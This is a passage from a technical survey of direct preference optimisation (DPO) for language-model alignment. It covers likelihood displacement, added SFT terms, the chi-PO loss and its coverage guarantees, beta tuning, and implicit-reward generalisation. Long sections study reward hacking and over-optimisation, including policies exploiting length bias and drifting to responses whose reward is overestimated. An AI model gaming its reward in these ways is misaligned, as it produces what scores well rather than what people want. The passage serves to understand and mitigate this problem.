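The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushes their probability down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons whether the judge was ChatGPT or Claude. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

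DPO's gradient weight should also limit the squeeze, because it shrinks the push on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that this reduction is often too weak in models that handle both images and text. If the rejected response is already very unlikely, the loss on the pair is small, but the remaining push can still be large enough to distort other probabilities. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the squeeze to downward pushes that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. The problem also occurs outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains on newly generated responses, and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before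 each update.

### Is a higher probability better?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether policies that keep the preferred responses likely perform best, as they should if falling probabilities were harmful in themselves. They trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, using six strengths of regularisation for each, and compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

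Neither a higher probability for preferred responses nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably produced better answers. The best models were usually in the middle of the range. Models that gave preferred responses a higher probability were better at recalling facts, while those that gave them a lower probability wrote more varied answers. A reward model judged the answers, so its biases affect these results, but the pattern agrees with the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues found.

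Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. The first is a drop in entropy across the ten most likely next tokens, which means the probability is spread less evenly among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first and later fell, often at about the time that answers started getting worse. They interpret this to mean that tokens from the preferred responses had by then become less likely than competing tokens. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes odd choices more frequent, such as switching to another language mid-answer.

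These findings are compatible with the collapse in refusals. In general chat, the responses closest to a good answer are probably other acceptable answers, so spreading probability to them does little harm and may help. But for an unsafe request, the main alternative to a refusal is compliance. A developer would learn more from sampling the policy's responses than from tracking the probability of the preferred responses in the data.

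### Adding an SFT term

The obvious repair is to reward the policy directly for keeping the preferred response likely. Many developers add an SFT term to the loss on each pair:

DPO loss − λ log π(y_w | x)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the extra term. Shi and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained this way. They also describe a variant meant to keep the preferred response's probability high relative to its probability under the reference model.

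In the example with one vote each way, the result depends on which term is added to the loss. A and B are each preferred once, so an SFT term on preferred responses breaks the tie in favour of probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. This stops C from gaining most of the probability, but it removes C altogether, although the data contain no evidence against it. A penalty that applies only when a preferred response falls below its reference probability is zero for any policy between this one and the reference. An SFT term on samples from the reference, including C, selects the reference itself, as the RLHF objective would with equal rewards.

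In practice, the term helps up to a point. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, it stopped the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further. Shi and colleagues tried four values of λ at three values of β. The term made little difference to performance in runs where it barely changed the preferred responses' probability. When it did change that probability, too high a value could again make the answers worse.

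Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which still calls displacement a critical issue, searches for small perturbations of the model that raise the preferred response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's. A perturbation that lowers both wouldn't qualify. The paper also suggests that pairs of similar responses contain useful information even when a margin-based loss can't use them safely.

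### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is the wrong restraint for this problem, because it grows too slowly as a policy moves to responses that the data rarely contain. They assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference. How well such data represent a policy π then depends on its coverage coefficient, which they define as

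C(π) = the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses

The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself. A larger value means the policy relies more on responses that are rare in the data. The table shows the coefficient for policies that always give one particular response.

| Reference's probability for the response | KL from reference | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
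| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the learned reward can be larger on the policy's responses than on the reference model's by a factor of about the square root of the coefficient. This factor rises from 1.4 in the top row to 1,000 in the bottom row, while the KL penalty rises only twentyfold. A policy can therefore gain more from responses whose reward is overestimated than it loses to the KL penalty.

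When a method chooses responses by their estimated rewards, it tends to pick ones whose rewards it has overestimated. One solution is a principle from reinforcement learning called pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. A response with little data behind it must then look much better than a familiar one before the policy will favour it.

### The χPO loss

Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. Let z be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. DPO's implicit reward is β log z, and χPO's is

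β(z + log z)

χPO is derived in the same way as DPO, but from an RLHF objective with a stronger penalty, which adds the χ² (chi-squared) divergence to the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is half of the amount by which the coverage coefficient exceeds one. Solving for the reward gives β(z + log z) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels within each pair as before. The KL divergence is still needed because, with a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails. χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to the range from −2R to 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

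| z | DPO: log z | χPO: z + log z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 104.6 |

The two functions almost agree for responses that have become much less likely, but they diverge quickly for responses that have become more likely. χPO requires a far larger reward than DPO for a hundredfold rise in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under χPO's objective can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, up to constants. With the KL penalty alone, as in DPO, the limit is exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. A response that the reference gives once in a million times could therefore reach about one in 90,000 under χPO and one in 45 under DPO.

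The extra z also discourages the two labelled responses from both losing probability. Suppose the preferred response has doubled in probability and the rejected one hasn't changed. The difference in log z is 0.69, and it stays at 0.69 if both probabilities then fall to a tenth of those values. The difference in z + log z drops from 1.69 to 0.79, so the χPO loss gets worse unless the rejected response falls further.

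χPO still doesn't break the tie between the conflicting votes. Its loss is also lowest when A and B are equally likely, whatever C's probability is. Its protection against unlabelled responses depends on restricting the set of policies that training may choose from, as well as on the new loss.

### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with any other policy π* and bound how much more true reward π* earns on average. Up to constants, and with a suitable β, the difference is at most

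V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of pairs, N is the number of policies that training may choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound depends on the coverage of π* alone, so χPO should do about as well as any policy that the data represent well. DPO's corresponding guarantees depend on the worst coverage of any policy it could have chosen. The result for χPO rests on several assumptions:

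- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R
- both responses in every pair come from the reference
- the set of available policies includes the best one under χPO's objective
- for every available policy, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V
- training finds the policy with the lowest loss

The best β also depends on C(π*), which developers don't know. A β chosen without this knowledge still gives a guarantee, but the bound grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. Like the generalisation bounds for DPO, this bound weakens quickly as preferences approach certainty, because of the factor e^(2R). Huang and colleagues prove that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can offer a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the best policy.

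Four responses illustrate the difference. One is safe, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth also has a reward of 0. The developer knows all this except which rare response has the reward of 1, and the dataset happens to contain neither rare response. Suppose training settles on the rare response with a reward of 0. If each rare response has a reference probability of 0.05, the policies are as follows.

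| Policy | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

At β = 0.1, DPO gives nearly all its probability to a response that no labeller saw. The safe response falls from 0.50 to 0.06 even though it wins most of its comparisons in the data. A larger β prevents this in this small case, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no value of β does.

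They also report that adding an SFT term to DPO fails on this kind of problem. Earlier papers had proved that DPO with an SFT term on the reference's responses needs good coverage of only one policy, just as χPO does. Those proofs assume that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two policies gives another policy in the set. Language models with a fixed architecture don't generally satisfy this, and the guarantee no longer holds without convexity. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with the practical benefits that Razin and colleagues found.

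### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
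| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With a standard β and one training pass, the two methods perform equally well, within the noise. χPO does better with longer training or a very small β, where DPO collapses. Part of this advantage comes from the same β imposing a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, and χPO's policies did stay closer to the reference. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β or too much training, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO. It also covers only one small model and one task.

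*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers a wider family of penalties, the f-divergences, which includes both KL and χ². Each f-divergence averages some function f of the probability ratio z. The usual choices of f are convex, meaning that their graphs never curve downwards. The paper identifies which functions keep the optimisation tractable and also stop the probabilities of both labelled responses from sinking towards zero, and some of these functions aren't convex.

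## Does DPO still suffer from reward hacking?

DPO policies get worse when training takes them too far from the reference, much as RLHF policies do, even though DPO never trains a separate reward model that the policy could hack. Researchers disagree about whether this is the same problem as in RLHF or ordinary overfitting. The answer matters in practice because more labels on the same pairs should fix overfitting but may not help with reward hacking.

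### What the term could mean

Reward hacking requires a learned measure of quality, and DPO has one in the implicit reward. This reward averages β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) over the policy's own responses and −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) over the reference's responses. Any policy that differs from the reference therefore scores higher than the reference on its own implicit reward, by β times the sum of the two divergences. In the earlier two-response example, where the policy's probabilities moved from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is β × (0.37 + 0.51), or 0.88β. If people like the responses less as this difference grows, the policy fits the definition of reward hacking.

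In RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the policy searches for responses that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, the implicit reward changes along with the policy, and the policy doesn't search because it generates nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues concede in their 2024 work on overoptimisation that reward hacking isn't well defined for DPO and similar methods. They still treat the decline as the counterpart of the one in RLHF because it follows the same pattern.

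Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They say that DPO's problem is overfitting to the training dataset, and that hacking in the RLHF sense can't arise because no reward model scores newly explored responses. In their comparison, DPO beat a PPO policy 62% of the time, which they attribute to severe reward hacking by PPO. But their standard PPO baseline had no KL penalty, so this result is stronger evidence about unrestrained RLHF than about DPO. They also list among DPO's weaknesses a bias towards responses outside the training data, which is hard to describe as overfitting.

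Huang and colleagues distinguish overoptimisation from overfitting because overoptimisation concerns responses that the data doesn't cover. They point out that online methods reduce the problem by gathering feedback on new responses. They designed χPO because they think existing algorithms make poor use of the data they have, and they don't conclude that a fixed dataset makes overoptimisation unavoidable.

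These positions lead to different predictions. A policy that is overfitting should get worse at ranking held-out pairs, especially after several passes through the data, whereas one that has drifted to untested responses may still rank those pairs well even as the responses it generates get worse.

### The curve from RLHF

The standard description of overoptimisation comes from a controlled study of RLHF, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the preference pairs, a second "proxy" reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any response, the experimenters could watch the two scores separate. As Rafailov and colleagues recount, the gold reward followed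 the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The slope is zero at the peak, d* = exp(a/b − 1). If u = d/d*, the gain as a fraction of its maximum is u(1 − log u), so the rescaled curve has the same shape for all positive a and b.

| KL, relative to KL at the peak | Share of the highest gain |
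|---|---|
| 1/16 | 60% |
| 1/4 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 9 | −30% |

Most of the improvement comes early. A policy that stops at a quarter of the optimal divergence from the reference model gets 85% of the possible gain, while one that continues to four times the optimum gets 61%.

Dai and colleagues used a similar set-up to examine why the proxy fails. Their gold model was based on Llama 3 8B, and their largest proxy had 2.7 billion parameters. They also modelled which tokens were plausible in the proxy's training data, and called a response unsupported if any of its tokens had a near-zero probability under this model. In three runs of PPO, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs with supported responses but only 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses rose during training, so the policy was producing more responses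 for which the proxy was little better than chance.

One remedy gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. With it, the gold reward kept rising at divergences where it had already begun to fall for policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty. Distance from the reference model is therefore only a rough guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

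### The same rise and fall in DPO

To look for this pattern without a reward model, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. Each model went through SFT and was then trained for one pass on about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, with each pair shown in random order.

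For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the training pass, then declined while the divergence kept climbing. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the pass is only about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150.

The timing is evidence against overfitting as the main explanation. In a single pass, each batch is new to the policy, so it cannot memorise a label by seeing it repeatedly. (InstructGPT's reward model did overfit in one pass, but there the same response appeared in up to eight pairs.) Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model are further evidence. Their DPO policy peaked after about half a pass and then got worse, although more passes made the damage much greater.

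A win rate from 256 posts has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring runs mean little. The hump is more convincing because it recurs across losses and sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also saw it with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

They then fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the results, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in that square root, but not Gao and colleagues' particular formula.

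Models trained with IPO declined less than those trained with the other losses, as Azar and colleagues' argument about finite targets would predict. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. But IPO also reached lower divergences at the same β, so some of its runs may not have moved far enough from the reference to get worse. The larger models were better and steadier than the 1-billion-parameter model, which declined almost at once, but this comparison needs the same caution because the smallest model also moved furthest from its reference.

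This trend makes it risky to apply the result to today's leading models. Pythia dates from 2023, and the largest version tested is tiny by current standards. If the benefit of size continues, the decline may be mild in a model a hundred times larger, or may begin only at a higher divergence. Rafailov and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test this.

### Held-out accuracy gives little warning

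Developers could avoid paying for thousands of judgements if another metric tracked the decline, but in the Pythia experiments neither the accuracy of the implicit reward nor the training loss did so reliably. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. It had almost no relation to the win rate for DPO or SLiC. For IPO there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

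This fits Kruzhilov's finding that held-out loss predicts win rate poorly. It also favours Huang and colleagues' account over Dai and colleagues'. If DPO were mainly overfitting its labels, the best policies should have ranked new pairs most accurately. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 256 posts also give a noisy estimate of accuracy, and that noise could hide a correlation.

Why would a policy that ranks responses well write badly? Rafailov and colleagues suggest an answer based on the token-level version of DPO. In that version, the estimated value of a partial response depends on every token that might come next, including tokens the data never show in that position. If q(t) is the estimated reward still to come after choosing token t, the value is

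β log Σ π_ref(t) · exp(q(t)/β)

Suppose the reference considers 100 next tokens equally likely and none of them leads to any reward, but the model mistakenly gives one of them a q of 1. The true value of the text so far is 0, but the estimate is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. With a small β, a single overrated token can make all the text leading up to it look good. Reinforcement learning from fixed datasets has long had this problem, known as bootstrapping from untested actions. It would explain why weakly constrained runs decline first, but Rafailov and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and don't measure these values directly.

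### A later test, with weighted pairs

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarisation test on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a gold reward model to score the outputs. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, as did DPO with an added SFT term and DPO with a length penalty. χPO was the only existing method in the comparison that avoided the decline.

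They trace the problem to the part of the loss that is supposed to restrain the policy. When the margin is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

0.69 − (β/2) · margin + (β²/8) · margin²

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last, squared term penalises it. If both responses came from the current policy, the squared term would pull the policy towards the reference in the same direction as a KL penalty. In a fixed dataset the responses come from an earlier model, so this holds only near the start of training. As the policy moves away, the squared term starts to push down the probability of both labelled responses. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in an example with four possible responses. At large β, the squared term and a true KL penalty pulled the policy in almost the same direction. At small β, they could pull in partly opposite directions.

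Their solution is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] × [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. A pair whose responses have both become half as likely gets a weight of 0.25. If each has lost 3 nats, the weight is 0.0025 and the pair has practically dropped out of training.

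The weighted method avoided the decline at β = 0.01 and levelled off at a divergence of about 30 nats. At β = 0.05, a more usual setting, the improvement was modest. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted method scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8% and χPO 6.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the weights as a form of automatic early stopping, which is probably the best way to understand the result. Reweighting can only stop the policy from learning more from pairs that no longer resemble what it writes, because it can't label responses that nobody compared.

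### Length as a worked case

Length is the clearest example of a feature that DPO exploits. Labellers often prefer longer answers, partly because they contain more information and partly because they look more thorough. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO amplifies this bias. Responses kept getting longer throughout training, even after the win rate stopped improving.

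Under the formula for the best policy, a slight bias in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose the reference gives a short answer and a long one equally often, and 60% of labellers prefer the long one. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 1, the best policy gives the long answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. The optimisation is working correctly, and RLHF with the same reward and β would produce the same result. The policy's preference for long answers is reward hacking if labellers were using length as a shortcut and don't want every answer to be long.

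RLHF policies also exploit length. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length the set-up allowed. Length exploitation is therefore common to both methods, and removing the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't prevent it.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely DPO's implicit reward follows length. For each Pythia model, they generated responses to held-out prompts and fitted the regression

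log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = γ · (length of y) + error

They then recorded R², the share of the variation that length explains. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and higher for policies kept close to the reference than for those allowed to move further from it. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, learns simple features such as length first.

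Part of this relation, though, arises because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and on the policy's own responses the average contribution per token is never negative. If every token added 0.4 nats, a 24-token response would have a log-ratio of 9.6 and a 48-token response one of 19.2, even if the policy had no preference for length. A high R² alone is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. The comparison between model sizes is more informative, since all the models share this effect.

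Penalising length only partly solves the problem. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a length penalty improved win rates after correction for length, but quality still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and in part of the range the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one. In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue results, a length penalty raised DPO's win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% according to a reward model, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% according to GPT-4. At least one of these judges must be a poor guide to what people want. GPT-4 may itself favour length, in which case the penalty did less harm than its win rates suggest.

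### Rare responses and unlucky labels

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two types of reward hacking that arise from chance errors on responses that are rare in the data. In Type I, a poor response wins a comparison by luck and the policy learns to favour it. In Type II, a good response loses by luck and the policy learns to avoid it, which can make a strong starting model worse.

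Suppose response A has beaten response B in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and a third response, C, appears only once, against A. If C's reward is 1 lower than A's, C still has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, no other comparison lowers its probability, so DPO's optimal policy always produces C, regardless of β and the 1,000 comparisons between A and B. If C is actually better than A but loses, the optimal policy never produces C, even if the reference model often does.

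This is the infinite optimum that Azar and colleagues described, but Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the damage doesn't depend on infinite scores. Their policies have three possible responses, each with an adjustable score between 0 and 1, which keeps every response's probability between about 0.16 and 0.58. True rewards also lie between 0 and 1. In some problems of this kind, DPO, IPO and χPO (the last only for β up to 1/3) have at least a 10% chance of falling short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 in expected reward. The same is true of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model.

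The 10% is the product of 1/e (37%) and 1/(1 + e) (27%). A comparison with a 1 in N chance of being drawn each time appears exactly once in a sample of N at least 37% of the time, and its label is wrong 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1.

The Type II result assumes that the reference model is already the best available policy. There is again at least a 10% chance of drawing an unlucky dataset, and training on it lowers the expected reward by more than 0.1. Adding an SFT term doesn't prevent this, because the term raises the probability of whichever response won the comparison.

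These results don't contradict the guarantee for χPO, which assumes that the responses in the data come from the reference model. Rashidinejad and Tian drop this assumption because many developers train on public datasets generated by other models. The data can then differ from both the reference model and the trained policy. Staying close to the reference doesn't help with either mismatch if the data cover the wrong responses. In Rashidinejad and Tian's three-response problems, the policies go wrong while remaining close to where they started.

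Each of the two types falls on both sides of the distinction that Huang and colleagues draw. The immediate cause is a chance error in a label, which is the usual cause of overfitting. The error does lasting damage because the data contain so few comparisons involving C, which is a coverage problem. More labels on C would fix it, but more data of the same kind would mostly add comparisons between A and B.

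To counter both types of reward hacking, Rashidinejad and Tian combine a more pessimistic objective with labels that change during training, so that doubtful pairs gradually lose their influence. They report gains of up to 13 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The method changes several things at once, so these gains don't show how much harm the two types do in ordinary DPO runs.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

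A policy can exploit a reward only where the reward is wrong, so it matters how accurately DPO's implicit reward scores new text. Several earlier comparisons found that implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than separate reward models do. This is surprising because both can be trained from the same starting model, with the same data and loss. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while DPO computes it from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

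In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that token probabilities tie the implicit reward to particular words. In a simplified case, training adjusts only the final layer, and every response is a single token. If the prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, training the model to prefer "Yes" over "No" might raise the score of "Yes" by 1 and lower that of "No" by 1.

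| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| "No" | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| "Nope" | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but it has lost exactly as much log-probability as "Nope", so the implicit reward scores "Sure" and "Nope" equally. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if the network represents "Sure" similarly to "Yes", because it learns a direction in representation space rather than a score for each word.

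Full training can make DPO's implicit reward less accurate than chance. Razin and colleagues trained separate reward models and implicit rewards on statements with four hand-written responses that agreed and four that disagreed, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the probability of the others.

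They then tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data, with rewards trained on either UltraFeedback chat data or a set of mathematics problems. In the table, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations for the rewards trained on chat, and a different set of mathematics problems for those trained on mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
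|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject (mathematics and code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject (chat and code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten percentage points more accurate than an explicit reward model on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. But every response a DPO policy writes is worded differently from those in its training pairs, so the implicit reward mostly has to score new wording, where it is less accurate.

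An implicit reward can recognise good responses that its policy almost never generates. This is evidence against another explanation for the gap, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must both judge and generate good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Given a map of connected points, the model had to recognise a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more often than the separate reward model's 98.0%, yet its policy never produced a valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model's. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio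 is 6.9 nats, but the policy will still almost never produce it.

It is unclear how much this affects the quality of DPO's responses. In the Pythia experiments, differences in implicit-reward accuracy barely predicted which policy wrote better summaries, so a ten-point loss in accuracy may harm a policy less than it appears to. Razin and colleagues suggest only that reliance on wording could be one reason DPO sometimes does worse than RLHF. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward and found that its presence didn't explain the gap. The weakness comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its tokens, so a better reference model is unlikely to fix it.

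## Which reference, how strong a pull, and is one needed at all?

A typical DPO run uses the SFT model as its reference and sets β to about 0.1. The derivation works for any positive β and any reference that gives every response some probability, so developers have to find the best settings by experiment. Some later methods remove the reference from the loss.

### Choosing β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two open 7-billion-parameter models that had already gone through SFT, Mistral-7B and Tülu 2. They trained the models on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own and a statistical correction offsets GPT-4's bias towards long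 answers.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate output |

Weakening the pull generally improved results up to a point and then made them worse, as Rafailov and colleagues also saw with Pythia. The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier work on the same two models, but they were close to values that failed. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 took Tülu 2 below its SFT model, and halving it again made the model collapse. With about 800 test prompts, the sampling error is roughly one percentage point, so the differences between neighbouring rows are often noise, but the collapse is too large to be explained that way.

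A small β lets the policy overturn the reference's ranking of a pair. Before DPO, Mistral-7B gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs. This share rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. However, the policy trained at β = 0.005 wrote worse answers than the one trained at β = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues also found that as β fell, DPO changed a small set of tokens more and more drastically. The token that ends a response lost the most probability of any common token, and responses became longer. DPO's pull applies to the total log-ratio of a response, so it can't prevent large changes concentrated in a few tokens. A drop of 10 nats on one token counts the same as a drop of 10 nats spread evenly over 300 tokens, although the first makes that token about 22,000 times less likely.

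A stronger pull helps with factual questions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and then asked it 22,267 trivia questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. DPO produced 1,701 of these at β = 0.05, 1,630 at β = 0.1 and 1,595 at β = 0.2, while accuracy rose slightly from 46.8% to 47.4%. These effects are small, but most of the AlpacaEval results point the other way, so a developer who tunes β on chat alone could lose some accuracy without noticing.

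### A separate β for each pair

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that a single β can't suit every pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would rank a pair if training had used a slightly different β.

Call the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one the gap. The DPO margin is then the policy's gap minus the reference's gap. Training a new policy for every β would cost far too much, so ε-DPO approximates the neighbouring policies by mixing the scores that the policy and the reference give each possible next token:

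- for a smaller β, β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε) × policy's score − ε × reference's score
- for a larger β, β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε) × policy's score + ε × reference's score

In the formula for the best policy, dividing β by some number multiplies the differences between log-ratios by that number. If the gap grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β for that training step, and if it grows as β rises, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next batch.

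The rule is easiest to understand when each response is a single token. The gap at the smaller β is then the policy's gap plus ε times the margin. If the policy's gap is 3 nats, the reference's is 1 and ε is 0.1, the estimated gap is 3.2. So ε-DPO lowers β on pairs with a positive margin and raises it on pairs with a negative one. For longer responses this is only a tendency, but Lee and colleagues found smaller average margins on the pairs whose β the rule would raise. A higher β enlarges the update on a pair with a negative margin, so the method trains harder on confusing pairs.

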